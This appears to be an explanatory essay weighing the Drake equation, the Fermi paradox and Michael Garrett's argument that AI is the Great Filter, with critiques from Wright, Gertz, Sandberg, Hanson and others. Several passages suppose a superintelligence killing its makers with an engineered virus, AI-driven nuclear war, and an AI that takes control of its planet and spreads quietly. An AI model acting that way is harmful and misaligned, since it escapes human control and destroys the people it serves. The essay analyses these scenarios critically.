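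Wright and colleagues also point out that Hart's argument works only if any spacecraft that reached the Solar System would lead to a permanent settlement on Earth. Humans don't settle everywhere they can reach on their own planet. An aircraft can cross the Earth in days, and we have had aircraft for decades, so the travel time is about a ten-thousandth of the time available. Even a thousand years ago the ratio was below one in a thousand. Yet most places on Earth show no obvious sign of people. If Hart claimed only that the Solar System contains no alien machines today, we wouldn't know whether he was right, because hardly anyone has looked.

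The analogy works well for a randomly chosen spot, which will probably be in an ocean, a desert or an ice sheet. It is less convincing for good farmland, most of which people have settled. We don't know which kind of place Earth would resemble to a visitor from another star. Hart's argument also covers billions of years, and every civilization that came this way in that time would have had to leave Earth alone or leave no trace that we have noticed. The absence of settlers is therefore still evidence, though Wright's answer makes it weaker than Hart thought.

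It is also in tension with the argument that technology would spread. Wright and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that no real physical or engineering obstacle prevents settlement of other stars, and that even slow and infrequent voyages would lead to exponential growth. The easier it is to fill the Galaxy with technology, the more we should wonder why none of it is obvious here. Another idea from the same paper could reconcile the two, though Wright has not offered it as a reply to Hart. A civilization might put its industry on uninhabitable "service worlds", which would let it spread very widely, and raise N(tech) enormously, without ever wanting Earth.

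### Keeping the equation or abandoning it

In *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021), John Gertz, a writer on SETI, shares many of these premises but would abandon the equation. He replaces R* with the number of separate patches of sky that a telescope can point at, because a signal might come from a probe or another galaxy rather than a star's planets. He drops fp because nearly every star has planets. Gertz counts more than a trillion places in the Solar System where life might have begun, including comets and tide pools, and concludes that life arises either around practically every star or almost nowhere. He combines fi and L into a single factor for detectability but concedes that even this can't be calculated, and says the only way to learn N is to find another civilization and ask it.

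Gertz's weakest step is to assume that life arises around practically every star because SETI would otherwise be "a pointless endeavor". That reason is not evidence that life is common, though the assumption may be sensible for someone who has already decided to search. The assumption also removes the factor that Sandberg and colleagues found most uncertain.

Gertz wants astronomers to survey the whole sky instead of choosing target stars. He estimates that the Allen Telescope Array in California could do this in 97 days, spending ten minutes on each patch. He thinks the equation was once extremely useful but now mostly "tends to hinder fresh thinking".

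Wright is more impatient with theories about the Fermi paradox than with the equation. Davis reports that the 2021 guide calls theoretical work on the paradox important but warns of "strongly diminishing returns that will persist until a detection is made", and advises theorists to "stay close to the data". In the blog post, Wright quotes the anthropologist Kathryn Denning's suggestion that this kind of work may be "nearly done".

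Other researchers have continued to use the equation for estimates despite Wright's objection. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) starts from the familiar point that "modest" assumptions in the Drake equation can predict a reasonable number of civilizations in the Galaxy, then looks for the most mundane explanation of why we haven't found them.

Wright still teaches the equation. His textbook, which the SETI Institute (2026) lists as *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Theory and Practice*, came out in January 2026. The provisional table of contents listed by the bookseller Abbey's (2026) includes a chapter on the Drake equation and the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use, followed by a chapter called "The Fermi Paradox: the optimists' puzzle".

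## What follows for the claim that AI is the Great Filter

One pessimistic answer to the optimists' puzzle is that civilizations don't last, which makes L short. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, makes the AI-filter argument, which is that advanced AI ends most civilizations and so explains why we see none.

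### How Garrett gets from AI to a small N

Garrett assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Galaxy, and that each develops AI early and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than its makers. He describes two ways AI could destroy these civilizations. Rival groups could hand military decisions to AI before it becomes superintelligent, and the speed of those decisions could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and their AI. Or a superintelligence could find its makers a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

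A civilization spread over several planets might survive, since a disaster on one would leave the others to learn from it. But Garrett thinks AI advances much faster than space travel. Superintelligence may be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth could take centuries. If the same holds everywhere, nearly every civilization faces the danger while it lives on only one planet. Garrett concludes that L is about 100 to 200 years.

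He then turns to the Drake equation. He puts R* × fp × ne at about 0.1, and fl × fi × fc at 0.1 as well, which he calls highly optimistic because biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. This gives

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

so an L of 100 to 200 years means an N of 1 or 2. Garrett points out that this is consistent with the failure of SETI surveys to find anything. Radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at a time and would almost certainly miss one or two civilizations.

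An L of 200 years is consistent with the surveys finding nothing, but so is a very wide range of other values. If L were a million years, N would be 10,000, or one civilization for every 10 million stars. A survey of 1,000 stars would then have a one in 10,000 chance of including one, so it would find nothing at least 99.99 percent of the time. With an L of 200 years, it would find nothing practically always. The surveys therefore give almost no support to the shorter figure, which Garrett took from his argument about AI and not from astronomical observations.

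AI would also have to destroy almost every civilization to be the Great Filter. Sandberg and colleagues argue that self-destruction of any kind would do little to explain the silence if only 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves. Using Garrett's numbers, if AI ended 99 percent of civilizations within 200 years and the rest lasted a billion years, the average L would be about 10 million years, as in Drake's example, and N would be about 100,000. For the survivors to add no more than one civilization to N, at most one civilization in ten million could survive. Garrett expects all civilizations to misjudge AI badly, but his only example is ours, which hasn't yet reached superintelligence.

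### The same N from different histories

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, shorten the Drake equation to N = Γ × L, where Γ is the yearly rate at which civilizations appear. Written this way, it is obvious that a low Γ and a long L can give the same N as a high Γ and a short L. Here are two galaxies that differ only in fl and L:

| | Brief civilizations | Rare life |
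|---|---|---|
| R* × fp × ne | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fl | 1 | 0.000001 |
| fi × fc | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L | 200 years | 200 million years |
| **N** | **2** | **2** |
| Civilizations that have arisen in 10 billion years | 100 million | 100 |

A search for civilizations can be equally likely to fail in two different galaxies, if civilizations stay at home and are equally easy to detect. In one galaxy, life begins on every suitable planet, but civilizations are brief, and AI has killed almost 100 million of them. In the other, life begins on only one suitable planet in a million, but a civilization that arises can expect to last 200 million years.

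Bayes' rule shows what this means for someone trying to choose between them. Call the AI filter A, rare life B and the silence S. Then

P(A given S) / P(B given S) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(S given A) / P(S given B)]

The last bracket compares how strongly each hypothesis predicts silence. If they predict it equally strongly, the bracket is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought rare life was nine times as likely as an AI filter before looking at the sky should still think so afterwards.

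Silence can still raise the probability of both an AI filter and rare life if it counts against a third possibility. Suppose someone initially gave a 5 percent probability to the AI filter, 45 percent to rare life, and 50 percent to a crowded Galaxy whose inhabitants we would certainly have noticed. Silence rules out the crowded Galaxy, so the other two rise to 10 and 90 percent. A defender of Garrett could fairly say that the silence has doubled the probability of an AI filter.

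This gain has a limit, however. An empty Galaxy would be silent, so the probability of silence is at least as high as the prior probability that the Galaxy is empty. Silence can therefore multiply the probability of any hypothesis by at most 1 divided by that prior probability. If the prior is 52 percent, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated, silence can't quite double the probability of an AI filter. If it is 10 percent, as Lumina found with fl set to 1, silence could raise the probability up to tenfold. The AI-filter argument thus depends heavily on confidence in a claim about chemistry, that life begins easily.

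Garrett has since supplied another history that gives the same N. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, keeps the formula and the 100 to 200 years but replaces L with τ, the time for which our present instruments could detect a civilization. He supposes that technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and that we can detect it only between a level Kmin, below which it is too weak, and a level Kmax, above which it works in ways we wouldn't recognize. The window is

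τ = ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α

If technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, the logarithm is about 14. Technology that doubles in capability every 25 years then stays detectable for about 500 years. Doubling every five years cuts this to about 100 years, and doubling every year to about 20.

In this version, AI shortens the window by speeding up progress, and civilizations need not die out. Garrett writes that they may be abundant and long-lived, and that the silence need not mean they are rare or destroy themselves. He doesn't withdraw the 2024 argument. But both papers reach an N of 1 or 2, one with civilizations dying out and the other with them surviving, so that number can't be evidence for either outcome.

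Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, reply to the 2024 paper along similar lines. They accept that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but point out that nuclear war, pandemics or climate change could produce much the same N. They also suggest an observation that would be more informative than silence: signs of life on many planets but no signs of technology, which they would count as evidence of a late filter. This would certainly count against rare life as the table defines it, but it would be weaker evidence for a late filter, because the hard step might lie between microbes and intelligence. It also wouldn't distinguish AI from other late filters.

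### What the two critiques imply

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord take the silence as evidence, mostly for an early filter. Wright doubts that there is a silence to explain, and if there isn't, we can't infer anything about fl or L from it.

The 2018 paper's passage on mistaken observations lets us place the two views on one scale. Let p be the probability that we would see nothing even if the Galaxy were full of civilizations, perhaps because we can't recognize their technology. If p is 0, the absence of settlers raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52 percent to 99.6 percent. If p is one half, seeing nothing reduces the weight given to an inhabited Galaxy from 48 to about 24, so the chance that we are alone is 52 / (52 + 24), or about 68 percent. If p is 1, the chance stays at 52 percent. Wright has not put a number on p, and he doubts radio searches more than he doubts the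 absence of settlers, so placing him toward the upper end is an inference.

Both views weaken the argument that the silence is a sign that humanity is doomed. They differ on whether we can take comfort in an early filter, as some people do. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, humanity has probably already passed the hardest step. If Wright is right, the silence is no reason to think so, since the filter might be early or late, or might not exist. This too is an inference from what Wright says about searching, not a claim he has made about AI.

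Wilman and colleagues reject the complaint that the search has barely begun. The last stage in Hanson's chain is an explosion of colonization, and they think we would have noticed that by now without much searching. This is Hart's argument, and Wright's answer to Hart applies here too.

Wright and colleagues observe that people have used fears of human catastrophe, such as nuclear war, biological war and climate change, to argue for a small L for as long as the Drake equation has existed. They regard this as projecting our own worries onto aliens. They don't discuss AI as a filter in that paper, but the criticism applies equally well to the L that Garrett derived from the pace of AI on Earth.

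### Would the AI itself be visible?

Another objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers might then spread across the Galaxy itself. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, described what lies beyond the filter as "expanding lasting life", and such an AI would seem to fit that description. Hanson later remarked that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible."

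*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops this remark into a trade-off. If many civilizations reach our stage and most of them build an AI that expands, we should see those AIs, or they should already have wiped us out. So the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect an expanding AI to kill us. Someone who thinks such an AI is the most likely thing to kill us should conclude that few civilizations reach our stage. *SIA says AI is no big threat* reaches a similar result from the view that our existence is evidence that civilizations like ours are numerous. If they are numerous, something stops nearly all of them from spreading visibly through space, and it must stop their AIs too.

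Garrett partly concedes the point, writing in 2024 that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He then takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilizations as a sign that the filter stops every civilization within a few centuries. This explanation works only if the AI also perishes, or at least stays where it is. The nuclear war he describes would have that result, but the engineered virus would leave a superintelligence in control of the planet.

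Even an AI that never left home could leave something to detect. Wright and colleagues note that solar collectors on an airless world might remain recognizable for hundreds of millions of years, and that automation and AI could keep technology working long after its makers were gone. Balbi and Ćirković also argue that how long a technosignature lasts is almost entirely separable from the age of the civilization that made it. Garrett's 200 years is how long a civilization survives, whereas L is how long it can be detected. If each of his civilizations left a relic that lasted 100 million years, his birth rate of 0.01 per year would give an N of 0.01 × 100 million, or one million. (Neither group makes this calculation.) Astronomers could easily have missed a million such relics, so the result doesn't refute Garrett, but it does show that N could be large even if civilizations die early.

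A defender of the AI filter can reply that the machines might fail too. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) argue that anything that has to keep transmitting needs energy and maintenance, so long-lived signals may be much rarer than short ones. In one case they consider, the probability of a given duration is inversely proportional to its cube, and 95 percent of signals last less than about four and a half years. The argument doesn't apply to passive relics, which need no upkeep.

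The AI might also keep quiet because its goals require nothing from the rest of the universe. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports Sergey Popov's proposal that rational AI would see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks that at least some AIs would want backups in case of disaster, and that these would take little energy to send. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector near Earth's orbit could gather in hours. At that speed it could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years. Ivliev therefore expects expansion by small, inconspicuous machines. He still concludes that no old civilization within reach of us reached that stage, because some trace should have turned up nearby.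 That conclusion seems premature, since hardly anyone has searched the Solar System for such a trace.

Quiet expansion would answer Hanson's objection, but it would also undermine the argument that AI is the Great Filter. If AIs can fill the Galaxy without our noticing, so can civilizations that kept control of their AI, and we might detect nothing even if no civilization had died out.

### Risk from AI without the silence

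These objections don't reduce the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI or use it to start a war. That risk depends on how the systems work and what people do with them. Garrett's worries about autonomous weapons and about rival nations evading regulation would be just as strong without the Drake equation.

*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* includes an example in which the location of the filter doesn't determine our risk from AI. Suppose a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of getting through the development of superintelligence safely. The sky would be silent because almost no planets produce intelligent life. We would already be past the filter, but our chance of disaster from AI would still be 90 percent.
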